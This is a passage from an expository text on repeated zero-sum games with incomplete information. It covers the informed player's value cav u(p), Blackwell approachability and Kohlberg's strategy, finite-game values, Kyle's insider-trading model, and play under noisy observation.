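The long-run value of being informed is cav u(p) − u(p), the difference between what the informed player can secure and what he would earn if he knew as little as his opponent. At p = 1/2 it is 1.5 per round in both the full-revelation game and the partial-revelation game. In the no-revelation game it is zero, because an uninformed row player would earn the same 2.5 as an informed one who never reveals what he knows. Learning the state before a very long game of this kind is therefore worth almost nothing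 per round. The player could use the knowledge in the last round if he knew when that was, but averaged over thousands of rounds the gain is negligible.

The informed player earns 2.5 per round only because his opponent doesn't know the state. He would earn the same if neither player knew it, and 0 if both did. His own knowledge is therefore worth nothing to him in the long run, but he should be willing to pay up to 2.5 per round to keep her from finding out.

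In the full-revelation game, by contrast, the informed player's knowledge is worth 1.5 per round, and his opponent's ignorance is worth nothing to him in the long run, because he earns 4 even when she knows the state. In the partial-revelation game he needs both her ignorance and his own knowledge, because he would earn only 3 if neither player knew the state or if both did.

### Scores other than the average

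In December 2025, Castellon Koltun and colleagues extended the informed player's side of the theorem to a much wider class of scores. The score may depend on the whole infinite sequence of moves, provided that changing the moves in any finite number of rounds leaves it unchanged, a property called tail measurability. The long-run average has this property, as does a score based on whether a research programme's breakthroughs occur more often than some threshold in the long run. A discounted sum of payoffs does not, because the early rounds count the most.

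For every score in this class, the most that the informed player can guarantee is again cav u(p), where u(p) is the value of the entire infinite game when neither player knows the state, since there may be no payoff for a single round. The splitting argument, which works for any bounded score, including discounted sums, shows that he can guarantee at least this much. The harder part of the proof shows that he can guarantee no more. Given his strategy, the uninformed player plays well for her current belief, changes her play only when that belief has moved appreciably, and can keep to one plan after finitely many changes.

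Their result also implies that the informed player never needs to reveal anything after the start of the game. If he spread the same disclosures over many rounds, the uninformed player could wait until they were over and then respond to everything she had learned. The rounds before then would not affect the score, so he would gain nothing from the delay.

With the long-run average, she can also hold him to cav u(p) without knowing his strategy, and so the game has a value. For the wider class this can fail. In the example that Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct, two states are equally likely, and the players take turns to choose between two actions, here called A and B. The informed player's score depends only on who chooses A infinitely often:

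| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She does, whatever he does | −1 | 2 |
| Only he does | −2 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

If neither player knows the state, the value is 1 at p = 0, 0 for any belief between 1/3 and 2/3, and −1 at p = 1. The informed player does best to move the belief from 1/2 to 0 with probability 1/4 and to 2/3 with probability 3/4, which guarantees him 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4.

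His opponent, however, has no strategy that limits his score to 1/4. Suppose she fixes a strategy and he knows it. He starts by choosing B every time in both states, and works out whether she would keep choosing A for ever if he continued. If she randomises, he waits until he can predict this with near certainty. If she would keep choosing A, he continues with B and scores −1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, an average of 1/2. If she would eventually stop, he continues with B in state 1 and scores 0, but in state 2 he switches to A for good and scores at least 1, so the average is at least 1/2. Waiting does not lower his score, because no finite number of rounds affects it.

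He can therefore guarantee only 1/4, while she cannot guarantee keeping him below 1/2. The outcome depends on which of them must commit to a strategy first, and the game has no value. The same gap appears in a second version, where a player's choices of A count only if they make up more than a tenth of that player's turns in the long run, so scoring rare events does not cause the gap. Castellon Koltun and colleagues leave open which properties of a score, beyond those of the long-run average, would ensure that a value exists.

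## What can the uninformed player guarantee without knowing the opponent's plan?

The informed player can secure cav u(p) with one lottery at the start. The theorem also requires that the uninformed player can stop him from earning more in the long run. This is fairly easy to prove if she knows his strategy and takes more work if she doesn't, but the rule she uses in the harder case is simple enough to carry out with pencil and paper.

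### If she knows his strategy

Take the no-revelation game and suppose her current belief is p. She knows that he will play Top with probability a in state 1 and b in state 2. She plays Left with probability 1 − p, which is optimal in the average table at p. He then earns 10 in state 1 with probability a(1 − p), and in state 2 with probability (1 − b)p, so his expected payoff in the round is

10p(1 − p)a + 10p(1 − p)(1 − b) = 10p(1 − p) + 10p(1 − p)(a − b)

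The first term on the right is u(p). The second is at most five times the expected movement in her belief, which is 2p(1 − p)|a − b|.

Now average over n rounds, starting from a prior of 1/2. Her possible beliefs before any given round average to the prior, so the expected value of u at those beliefs is at most cav u(1/2) = 2.5. The limit on belief movement allows an expected total of at most √n/2, and five times that, spread over n rounds, is 2.5/√n. His average payoff is therefore at most

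2.5 + 2.5/√n

This bound is 5 for a single round, which equals the one-round value. It falls to 2.75 for 100 rounds and 2.525 for 10,000. Renault proves the same kind of bound for any finite number of states and moves, with cav u(p) in place of 2.5 and a constant that depends on the prior and the largest payoff.

### From a reply to a guarantee

Her odds in this argument depend on her belief, which she cannot compute without a and b. For a game of fixed length, the minimax theorem shows that she doesn't need to know them. If she can hold him to 2.75 over 100 rounds whenever she knows his strategy, he cannot guarantee more than 2.75, so by the theorem she has a single strategy that holds him to 2.75 whatever he does. Renault extends this to games with no fixed end by having her play that strategy for 100 rounds, forget everything that has happened, and start again as if her belief were still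 1/2. Forgetting is safe because anything he does in the second block he could have done in the first. With longer blocks, she can hold him as close to 2.5 as she likes.

That completes the proof, but it is little help to someone who has to play. The minimax theorem proves that a strategy exists without describing it, and a complete strategy for even a ten-round block needs an instruction for each of 349,525 possible histories.

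### Blackwell's theorem

A better method comes from Blackwell's (1956) *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, which predates the disarmament project and studies repeated games in which each round produces several numbers at once. Since more of one number may mean less of another, a player can choose a target region and try to steer the average of the payoffs into it. Blackwell called the region approachable if she can do this in the long run against any opponent.

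In a single round, the uninformed player often can't guarantee the result she could get if she knew her opponent's plan. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the two numbers to be equal. If she knew her opponent's number she would copy it, but no number she chooses in advance will match every number he might choose. Over many rounds, she can bring the averages of their numbers close together by copying the number he chose in the previous round. After n rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/n, even if he knows what she is doing.

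Blackwell's theorem covers closed target regions that are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Such a region is approachable exactly when, for any odds the opponent chooses, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoffs inside it. So if she could reach the target by moving after learning the opponent's odds, she can also reach it on average while moving at the same time as the opponent.

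The method has three steps, which Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, set out as an algorithm:

1. Work out the average payoffs so far. If they are inside the target, play anything.
2. If they are outside, find the nearest point of the target and draw a line through it, at right angles to the direction in which the average lies. The average is now on one side of the line and the whole target is on the other.
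3. Choose odds that put the next expected payoffs on the target's side of the line, whatever the opponent does.

The third step is an ordinary zero-sum game because the only number that matters is the position relative to the line. The next payoffs can land far from the target, as long as they don't, on average, push further in the wrong direction.

### One score for each state

Blackwell's model has no private information and no prior, but Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, used it to construct an optimal strategy for the uninformed player. After each round she has seen both moves and knows the payoff table for each state, so she can look up what the informed player would have earned in either one. She keeps a running average of these payoffs for each state. One of the two averages is his actual average payoff, and because she doesn't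 know which, she plays to keep both low.

She sets a cap on each score using a straight line that touches the graph of cav u at the prior and lies nowhere below it. The line's height at p = 1 is the cap for state 1, and its height at p = 0 is the cap for state 2. If she keeps both scores at or below their caps, his expected payoff is at most the average of the caps weighted by the prior. That average is the line's height at the prior, which is cav u(p).

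In the no-revelation game with a prior of 1/2, the line touches the top of the arch and is horizontal, so both caps are 2.5. With a prior of 0.7, the line slopes downwards, and the caps are 0.9 for state 1 and 4.9 for state 2. She sets a lower cap for the likelier state and can allow a higher one for the other because it has less weight in the average. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 4.9 = 2.1, the value at that prior.

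We still need to check that she can enforce the caps. Suppose one or both scores exceed their caps, and let q be state 1's share of the total excess. The third step requires her to keep the next payoffs, weighted by q and 1 − q, no higher on average than the caps weighted the same way. The weighted payoffs form the average table at q, so she can hold them to u(q) on average. This is low enough because u(q) is at most cav u(q), which is at most the height of the line at q, and that height equals the weighted cap.

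She therefore plays as if q were her belief, although it isn't one. It rises when the informed player has done too well in the state 1 table, whether or not the state is 1. For the three example games at a prior of 1/2, the method gives these rules:

| | Both caps | Her play when state 1 has share q of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| No-revelation | 2.5 | Left with probability 1 − q |
| Full-revelation | 4 | Right if q is above 1/2, otherwise Left |
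| Partial-revelation | 4.5 | Left if q is below 1/4, Center if it is above 3/4, otherwise Right |

Only the no-revelation game requires her to randomise.

### Eight rounds by hand

In the no-revelation game the state 1 score rises only after Top/Left and the state 2 score only after Bottom/Right. Suppose she tosses a coin whenever neither score is above its cap, as in the first round. One possible course of play is:

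| Round | Chance of Left | Her column | His row | State 1 score | State 2 score | New q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Left | Top | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Right | Bottom | 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Left | Top | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 1/6 | Right | Top | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | Right | Bottom | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/2 | Right | Top | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/2 | Left | Bottom | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1/2 |
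| 8 | 1/2 | Right | Top | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |

After round 3, for example, the scores exceed their caps by 4.17 and 0.83. State 1 has five sixths of the total excess, so she plays Left with probability 1/6.

In round 2 she was certain to play Right. An opponent who knew her rule could have predicted this and played Bottom, which would have earned him 10 if the state was 2. But in that case he would have earned nothing in round 1, because Top/Left gives him points only in state 1. She can safely be predictable when one score is too high and the other has room to rise. She was also lucky in the last three rounds. In each, he had an even chance of adding 10 to one of the scores, and he missed every time.

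### How large the error can be

Luck matters less as the game goes on. Let E₁ be the total excess for state 1, that is, the sum of the state 1 payoffs so far minus 2.5 per round, or zero if this is negative. Define E₂ in the same way for state 2. If the next round's payoffs in the two tables are g₁ and g₂, then E₁² + E₂² increases by at most

2E₁(g₁ − 2.5) + 2E₂(g₂ − 2.5) + (g₁ − 2.5)² + (g₂ − 2.5)²

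Since E₁ is the share q of the total excess, the first two terms sum to 2(E₁ + E₂)(qg₁ + (1 − q)g₂ − 2.5). When she plays Left with probability 1 − q, the weighted payoff qg₁ + (1 − q)g₂ averages 10q(1 − q) whichever row he chooses. This average is at most 2.5, so the first two terms sum to zero or less on average. The last two sum to at most 7.5² + 2.5² = 62.5.

After n rounds the expected value of E₁² + E₂² is therefore at most 62.5n, and the expected excess in either state is at most √(62.5n), or about 7.9√n. Dividing by n gives a bound on his average payoff in each state:

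2.5 + 7.9/√n

This is about 3.29 after 100 rounds and 2.58 after 10,000. Blackwell's general theorem has the same kind of proof, and Renault uses it to bound the error by 2M/√n in any game of this type, where M is the greatest length of a payoff vector. Here M is 10, so the general bound is 20/√n, about two and a half times the error bound calculated for this game.

Judging by these bounds, the uninformed player's guarantee in a short game is worse when she doesn't know her opponent's strategy, at 3.29 rather than the 2.75 she could ensure by tracking her belief correctly. In the long run, not knowing his strategy doesn't worsen her guarantee.

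### What the guarantee is worth

A player who follows this rule learns the state only by accident and doesn't consider what her opponent is trying to do, but she holds him to the same long-run payoff as someone who knew his whole strategy and replied perfectly. Deception doesn't help him either. The bluff that earned 9.5 per round over 20 rounds against an opponent who had misjudged his strategy can earn him at most about 4.3 per round against this rule, and less in a longer game.

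The guarantee also holds in each state separately, so she doesn't depend much on having the right prior. If she sets both caps at 2.5 because she believes the coin is fair, she will hold him to 2.5 even if the coin gives state 1 with probability 0.7. With the correct prior, she would have held him to 2.1.

By following the rule, she gives up the chance to profit from his mistakes. Suppose he follows the state in every round, so he always plays Top in state 1. A player who understood this would play Right from the second round on, and he would earn nothing more. If she instead follows the rule and tosses a coin whenever there is no excess, she plays Left about a quarter of the time, and he keeps earning 2.5 per round indefinitely. When both scores are below their caps, the method allows any move, so she can do better, but it does not specify how.

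### The link to no-regret learning

Blackwell's method is also one of the origins of no-regret learning, a branch of machine learning about making repeated decisions when an adversary may choose what happens next. A player's regret for a move is how much better she would have done by making that move every time. In the game without secrets, the column player pays 5 at Top/Left and Bottom/Right. If her opponent plays Top seven times and Bottom three times, she would have paid 15 by always playing Right. If she paid 25, her regret for Right is 10, or 1 per round. A no-regret method drives the average regret for every move down to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

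A player who wants no regret must keep several running averages at or below zero in the long run, so this is an approachability problem. James Hannan published the first no-regret algorithm in 1956, and Blackwell pointed out the same year that his own approachability theorem led to one with essentially the same guarantee. Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that any no-regret algorithm for a broad class of decision problems can be turned into an approachability algorithm. They used this connection to build the first efficient method for calibrated forecasting, in which it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 30%. In June 2026 Lee and colleagues added another problem to the family, in which the average slope of a learner's losses must go to zero. They showed how to convert algorithms to and from this problem while increasing the error by at most a constant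 factor.

Running a no-regret algorithm on the average table does not guarantee that the uninformed player is safe. In state 1 of the no-revelation game, suppose the informed player plays Top at random in 49% of rounds. Left is then slightly the better column for her in the average table, so the algorithm will eventually have her play Left almost always. Her regret is close to zero, but he earns 10 in 49% of rounds, or 4.9 per round. In state 2 he plays Top 51% of the time, which leads her to play Right, and he again earns 4.9. Under Kohlberg's rule she would notice that one score was far above 2.5 and change columns. She can't see this in the average table because a high score in one state and a low one in the other can have the same average as two moderate scores.

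### What she still has to know

The uninformed player has to know every payoff table that might apply. Suppose the true table is a third one that she has not thought of, which pays her opponent 10 at Top/Right and nothing elsewhere. If he plays Top in every round, her state 1 score leads her to play Right about three quarters of the time, and he earns about 7.5 per round. Her state 1 score stays close to its cap and her state 2 score stays at 0, so she would see nothing wrong in her records.

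Each round must also have its own payoff. If the outcome depends on the whole sequence of moves instead, she has no scores to track. Castellon Koltun and colleagues therefore have her respond to changes in her belief, which again requires knowing his strategy.

Finally, she has to see his moves, or at least some evidence of them. If she saw nothing in the no-revelation game, she could do no better than toss a coin in every round, and he could follow the state forever and earn 5. *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2013) describes a game with the same difficulty, in which each round's pair of payoffs is (0, 0), (1, −1) or (−1, 1) and the player wants both averages to end up at or below zero. She can achieve this if she sees her opponent's moves, but if she sees nothing, he can repeat one move until one of the averages is at least 1/2.

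Between these extremes, she may see signals that depend only partly or randomly on his moves. Perchet's *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) determines which convex targets are approachable with such signals and uses the result to construct a nearly optimal strategy for the uninformed player. Mannor and colleagues explain how to adapt Kohlberg's approach. She keeps the same odds for a whole block of rounds, gives every column at least a small probability, and estimates how often each signal occurs. She then assumes the worst payoffs consistent with those frequencies and updates her scores once per block. The scores still approach their caps, but more slowly, because she must use some of her moves to find out what he is doing.

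## How long does the advantage of a secret last?

The value cav u(p) is a limit for very long games. In a shorter game the informed player can secure more, because the uninformed player has fewer rounds in which to respond to what she learns. How much more depends on the number of rounds, the payoffs, and how much early rounds count compared with late ones.

### Working back from the last round

A game of n + 1 rounds consists of one round followed by a game of n rounds that starts from a new belief. Jacquemet and Koessler use this to compute the values one length at a time, with a recursive formula:

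v_{n+1}(p) = 1/(n + 1) × max_x min_y [ g(p, x, y) + n × Σ_i q_i v_n(p_i) ]

Here x gives the informed player's probability of playing each row in each state, y gives his opponent's probability of playing each of her actions, and g is the expected payoff, all for the first round only. The sum runs over his rows, where q_i is the probability that he plays row i and p_i is her belief about the state after seeing him play it.

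In a single round of the no-revelation game, she chooses the column that pays him nothing in the likelier state, so he earns on average 10 times the probability of the less likely state. This is 5 when her belief is 1/2 and 2.5 when it is 3/4.

Suppose there are two rounds and the prior is 1/2. In the first round he plays Top with probability a in state 1 and b in state 2. He earns 5a if she plays Left and 5(1 − b) if she plays Right. She can hold him to the smaller amount, which is at most the average of the two, 2.5 + 2.5(a − b). In the second round he earns 10 times the probability of whichever state is then less likely, which averages 5 − 5|a − b| over her two possible beliefs. A difference of d between a and b therefore adds at most 2.5d to his first-round payoff and reduces his second-round payoff by 5d. He should hide the state in the first round by tossing a fair coin, which earns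 2.5, and follow the state in the second, which earns 5. His total is 7.5, or 3.75 per round.

Hiding the secret until the last round and then using it earns the informed player 2.5(n − 1) + 5 over n rounds. Jacquemet and Koessler show that no plan does better for up to three rounds, but that from four rounds on he should reveal a very small amount of information before the last round. With three rounds left, his total is 10 at any belief between 3/7 and 4/7. In the first of four rounds he can therefore play his favoured row with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, which moves her belief from 1/2 to one end of that range. He earns 2.86 in that round instead of 2.5 and loses nothing later, so his total rises from 12.5 to 12.86.

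### Values of the three games

The values that Jacquemet and Koessler computed for the three example games, at a prior of 1/2, are:

| Rounds | No-revelation | Full-revelation | Partial-revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Limit | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

In the full-revelation game, the informed player follows the state however many rounds are played, and he gets more than the long-run rate only in the first round. His total is therefore always exactly 1 more than it would be at that rate.

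In the partial-revelation game, the informed player has no extra gain left after one round. Over two rounds, he can earn 9 by using the single lottery, which secures 4.5 in each round, or by following the state, which earns 6 and then 3. Over three rounds, the lottery earns 13.5, compared with 12 for following the state.

None of the columns ever rises, because v_n is a concave function of the belief. The informed player could always run a lottery himself before play begins, so his value at p is at least the average of his values at any beliefs into which he could split p. On average, changes in her belief therefore cannot raise the value of the remaining rounds to him.

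Renault suggests a proof by induction that builds on this. Suppose that n rounds are worth no more per round than n − 1 rounds, and consider a game of n + 1 rounds. After the first round, the other n are worth n × v_n at the new belief, which we can split into n − 1 rounds at v_n and one more round at v_n. By assumption, the n − 1 rounds are worth no more than a game of that length, so together with the first round they are worth at most n × v_n(p). The other round is worth at most v_n(p) on average, by concavity. The total is at most (n + 1) × v_n(p), so n + 1 rounds are worth no more per round than n. The same steps without the n − 1 rounds show that two rounds are worth no more per round than one.

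### How fast the excess disappears

The excess is the amount by which v_n(p) is higher than cav u(p). Renault's general bound on it is

M × Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n

where M is the largest payoff in absolute terms and p_k is the prior probability of state k. With two equally likely states the sum is 1, so the excess is at most M/√n. His total gain from the shortness of the game can therefore grow with the number of rounds, but no faster than its square root.

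In the no-revelation game it grows much more slowly than that. As with the 3/4 plan, moving her belief by an average of m gains him at most 5m once and costs him at least 10m² in each of the k rounds that follow. The net gain, 5m − 10km², is largest when m = 1/(4k), and is then 5/(8k). In the last round there is no later cost, and he gains at most 2.5. Adding up all the rounds, he can earn at most

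2.5 + 5/8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

more than he would by hiding throughout. This comes to about 5.7 over 100 rounds and 8.6 over 10,000, compared with totals of 250 and 25,000 from hiding. The calculation also gives him a rough schedule. With 100 rounds to follow, he should move her belief by no more than about 0.0025, and with three to follow by about 0.08, close to the 1/14 that is optimal at the start of a four-round game.

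He can gain much more in games where exposure costs nothing. Shmuel Zamir found the first example in 1971, with these payoffs for the informed player:

| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

If nobody acts on the state, this game is worth 0 at every belief, so u and cav u are both 0. The informed player's long-run average is therefore 0 whatever he does with his secret. But because u is the same at every belief, revealing part of the secret now doesn't lower what he can earn by hiding the rest later.

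At belief p, the uninformed player's best strategy in the average table is to play Left with probability (2 − p)/4. If she does this and he plays Top with probability a in state 1 and a smaller probability b in state 2, his expected payoff in the round is 2p(1 − p)(a − b), which equals the expected movement in her belief. To maximise his total payoff, he therefore has to maximise the total movement over n rounds. The limit on squared movement allows more total movement when the steps are small, so he should spread the disclosure over the whole game. If her belief starts at 1/2, that limit alone shows that his expected total cannot exceed 0.5√n.

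Mertens and Zamir, in *The normal distribution and repeated games*, found the exact rate. As n grows, √n × v_n(p) approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the point with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. When p is 0.5, this height is about 0.4, so his total gain is about 0.4√n, or 4 over 100 rounds and 40 over 10,000. When p is 0.1, the height is about 0.18, so his total gain over 100 rounds is about 1.8.

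The normal curve also arises with other payoffs. *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* derives it from the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent random amounts is approximately normal. Mertens and Zamir (1995), in *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, extended the result to games with two moves for each player. In these games, the excess is a coefficient times the normal height, divided by √n, plus terms that shrink faster. The coefficient can be zero, which leaves only the faster-shrinking terms.

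Zamir's example shows that no general bound can shrink faster than 1/√n when the players see each other's moves. If the uninformed player sees only signals of those moves, the excess can shrink more slowly. Renault reports a worst case of order 1/n^(1/3) for signals that do not depend on the state. After 1,000 rounds, 1/n^(1/3) is 0.1, while 1/√n is about 0.03.

### When the informed player moves first

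This excess arises entirely because the players move at the same time. She has to choose her column before she sees the row he plays in that round, so she can use what it reveals only from the next round on. Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Zamir showed in 1973 that the excess is zero in a game of any length if he moves first in each round and she sees his row before she replies.

To prove this, let u(p) now be the value of the average table when the row player moves first and the column player sees his move. After seeing each row, she updates her belief to p_i and picks her best column at that belief, so he earns at most u(p_i) in that round. Her beliefs average to the prior, so his expected payoff in any round is at most cav u(p). He can secure that amount with a single lottery, as before, regardless of how many rounds the game lasts.

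Moving first also lowers u itself. In the no-revelation game, she can answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left even when neither player knows the state, so he earns 0.

| Game | One round, simultaneous | Long run, simultaneous | Any length, row seen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-revelation | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Full-revelation | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial-revelation | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the no-revelation game, the informed player depends on surprise as well as secrecy. If he moves first in the other two games, he loses only the bonus he could have earned in a short game.

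### Impatient players

Many contests have no known last round to save the secret for, and the players care less about later rounds than earlier ones. Renault models this by giving round t the weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), where λ is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the first round has weight λ. The same weights also work for a game that ends after each round with probability λ, because the players then reach round t with probability (1 − λ)^(t−1).

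With these weights, following the state at once in the no-revelation game scores 5λ, and hiding it for ever scores 2.5. Using the secret at once is therefore better when the first round has more than half of the total weight (λ > 1/2). The threshold happens to be the same in the partial-revelation game, where following the state scores 6λ + 3(1 − λ) and the single lottery secures 4.5. In the full-revelation game he should follow the state however patient he is, which scores 4 + λ.

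The best plan in the no-revelation game usually differs from both of these. Even when λ is small, the informed player should use a little of the secret at once, because a small enough step always gains him more than it loses him later. With λ = 0.1, the best single step is about 0.03.

If λ is between 1/2 and 2/3, following the state beats hiding, but he can do better still by sometimes bluffing. Suppose he plays the wrong row in the first round with a small probability ε. This lowers his average payoff in that round by 5ε. After a bluff, however, she is almost certain of the wrong state and keeps choosing the column that can give him 10. He can exploit this for many rounds if he mostly plays the bluffer's row afterwards even when he did not bluff. This doesn't lower his payoff, because when he has not bluffed, her column gives him 0 whichever row he plays. The bluff therefore gains him close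 to 10ε in the later rounds, which have a combined weight of 1 − λ. It raises his overall payoff if 10(1 − λ) is more than 5λ, which means λ is below 2/3.

When λ is above 2/3 and the prior is 1/2, he should play the true state's favoured row from the first round. At other priors, he should always play the favoured row in the less likely state, and in the likelier state play that state's favoured row just often enough that she gains nothing from preferring one column. If the prior is 2/5, her belief after one round is either 0 or 2/3. From 2/3 it moves to 1 or 1/2, and from 1/2 to 0 or 1, so she learns the state within three rounds. If the prior is 0.41, learning it can take ten rounds. Almost identical priors can therefore call for very different plans, and this affects the graph of the value. Renault cites a proof by Mayberry that when λ is between 2/3 and 1, the graph has no well-defined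 slope at any prior that is a fraction of whole numbers.

### Insider trading

Economists have studied the timing of private information most closely in financial markets. An insider who knows that a share is underpriced wants to buy it, but his buying drives the price up and lets others infer what he knows.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with one insider, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total order, so they can't tell how much of it came from the insider. They set the price equal to the asset's expected value given the orders so far, so they break even on average. The insider's expected profit therefore equals the noise traders' expected loss.

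Suppose the market makers expect the asset to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. With only one auction, Kyle's equations imply that each share in the total order moves the price by half a cent. The insider orders 100 shares for every dollar by which the true value differs from $100. If the asset is worth $110, he buys 1,000 shares, pays $105 on average, and makes an expected profit of $5,000. He doesn't buy more because each extra share would raise the price of all the others. The auction reveals half of his information, in that it halves the variance the market makers assign to the asset's value.

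With many auctions in a day, he trades a little in each. In the limit of continuous trading, his information enters the price at a constant rate. Half of the variance is gone midway through the day, and the price reaches the true value by the close. His expected profit is exactly double that of the single auction, or $10,000 in the example.

The constant rate follows from two requirements. First, an order of a given size must move the price by the same amount all day. If later orders moved it less, the insider could make unlimited profit by buying heavily now to push the price up and selling later at a higher average price than he paid. If later orders moved it more, he would use all his information immediately. Second, the market makers' prices must be right on average. When the effect of an order is constant, the insider would earn the same with any timing that brought the price to the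 true value by the close, but only a steady release meets this second requirement.

If the noise traders double their orders, the insider doubles his, and his profit doubles. Prices reveal as much as before, so his advantage lasts the whole trading day. Its size depends on how much random trading there is to hide his orders. The advantage also depends on his being the only insider. In later models with two or more insiders who know the same thing, each hurries to trade before the others, and if auctions are frequent, prices reflect nearly all of the information almost at once.

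De Meyer (2010), in *Price dynamics on a stock market with asymmetric information*, removed the noise traders and returned to Aumann and Maschler's model. Two traders exchange an asset for money over n rounds, and only one of them knows what the asset will be worth at the end. Because each sees the other's moves, the insider has to hide his information by choosing his moves at random, with odds that depend on what he knows. The price is the asset's expected value given his past moves, so it changes in response to his random choices. In Kyle's model, by contrast, the form of the price movements depends on the assumptions about the noise traders.

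De Meyer proved that as the number of rounds grows, the price movements approach a limit that depends only on the prior odds of the asset's possible values. The trading rules don't affect this limit as long as they meet five conditions, including that it makes no difference whether traders count in dollars or cents and that private information is worth something. Suppose the asset will be worth either $0 or $100 with equal probability. In the limit, its price in dollars behaves like the percentage chance that a continuous random walk, started at zero, will end the period above zero. With other priors, the same construction yields the price movements that Black and Scholes assumed in their option-pricing formula.

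In the model, the uninformed trader loses on average, so she would do better not to trade at all. De Meyer responds to this problem by arguing that some traders have no choice. Most exchanges require market makers to quote prices for both buying and selling, and limit the gap between the two.

How long the advantage lasts depends heavily on the smallest unit of currency. *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) compares two versions of an earlier model by De Meyer and Saley, in which both traders name a price in each round and the higher bidder buys one unit from the other at that price. If the traders can name any price, the insider's total profit grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If prices must be whole cents, his total profit stays below a fixed limit however long trading continues, and his optimal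 plan reveals the secret after finitely many rounds. When any price is allowed, he can profit from a tiny change in his bid that reveals very little, whereas with whole cents the smallest profitable change reveals a substantial part of what he knows.

Sandomirskiy traces the difference to the uninformed player's best reply when neither player acts on the state. In games where that reply is worth 0 at every belief, the informed player's total gain is bounded if the uninformed player always has an optimal reply among a finite set of mixed strategies. The gain grows like √n if her optimal mixed strategy is unique and changes with the belief over some range of beliefs. In Zamir's example, the optimal probability is (2 − p)/4, which changes with p, so the gain grows like √n.

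These theories are hard to test in modern markets because researchers seldom know when private information arrived or when its holders expected it to become public. In *Those Who Know Most*, Koudijs (2015) studied a cleaner case from the eighteenth century, when investors traded English securities in both London and Amsterdam. Private news from London reached Amsterdam on sailing boats that left only twice a week and could not sail in bad weather. Koudijs found price movements consistent with Kyle's model, with private news entering Amsterdam prices at a speed that depended on how long insiders expected to have it to themselves.

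## Can poor visibility, a changing secret or separate opponents protect the informed player?

The informed player's extra profit fades because his opponent sees his moves clearly and what she learns from them stays true. If she saw less, or if the state kept changing, he might be able to use his knowledge for longer. If he faces several opponents at once, it also matters whether each can watch him play the others.

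### A watcher who misreads moves

In some games, the uninformed player sees a signal instead of the row, and the signal's odds may depend on the row, her column and the state. For these games, Renault defines non-revealing play as play that gives her signals the same odds in every state she considers possible, whichever column she chooses. The non-revealing value u(p) is the most the informed player can secure in one round with such play, or minus infinity if no such play exists. With this definition of u, the long-run value is still cav u(p), as it was when she saw every move.

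In the no-revelation game, let her misread each row with probability e, taking Top for Bottom or Bottom for Top. If he plays Top with probability a in state 1, she reads Top with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

In state 2, b replaces a. For any e below 1/2, the two probabilities are equal only if a = b, so he still has to ignore the state to reveal nothing. That leaves u unchanged, and with a prior of 1/2 the long-run value is still 2.5. If e is exactly 1/2, her reading is independent of his row, so he can follow the state for ever and earn 5 per round.

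The long-run value doubles between e = 0.49 and e = 0.5 because it takes no account of how many rounds payoffs need to approach it. Suppose he follows the state from the start and she misreads 40% of his moves. Her best guess is the state most of her readings indicate, and he earns 10 whenever she guesses wrong. His expected payoff is 5 in the first round, 4 in the second and 3.17 in the sixth, and it first drops below 2.5 in the twelfth. For 28 rounds, his total stays ahead of what he would have earned by hiding. With perfect visibility, the two totals were level after two rounds.

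If he follows the state for ever, his expected payoffs add up to 5/(1 − 2e)². (Her correct readings minus her misreadings form a random walk that drifts upwards, and the formula comes from adding up her chances of guessing wrong in each round.) The total is 5 if she sees perfectly, 125 if e = 0.4 and 12,500 if e = 0.49. Hiding earns 2.5 in every round, so its total must overtake the total from following the state within 50 rounds at e = 0.4 and within 5,000 at e = 0.49. In a 100-round game with e = 0.49, he should follow the state, which still earns him about 4.2 in the last round, compared with 2.5 from hiding.

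He can't do much better with a subtler plan. For a given use of the secret, misreading shrinks the expected movement in her belief by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the limit on total movement lets him use the secret 1/(1 − 2e) times as much. His average over n rounds is therefore at most

2.5 + 2.5 / ((1 − 2e)√n)

With e = 0.4 this is 3.75 over 100 rounds and 2.625 over 10,000.

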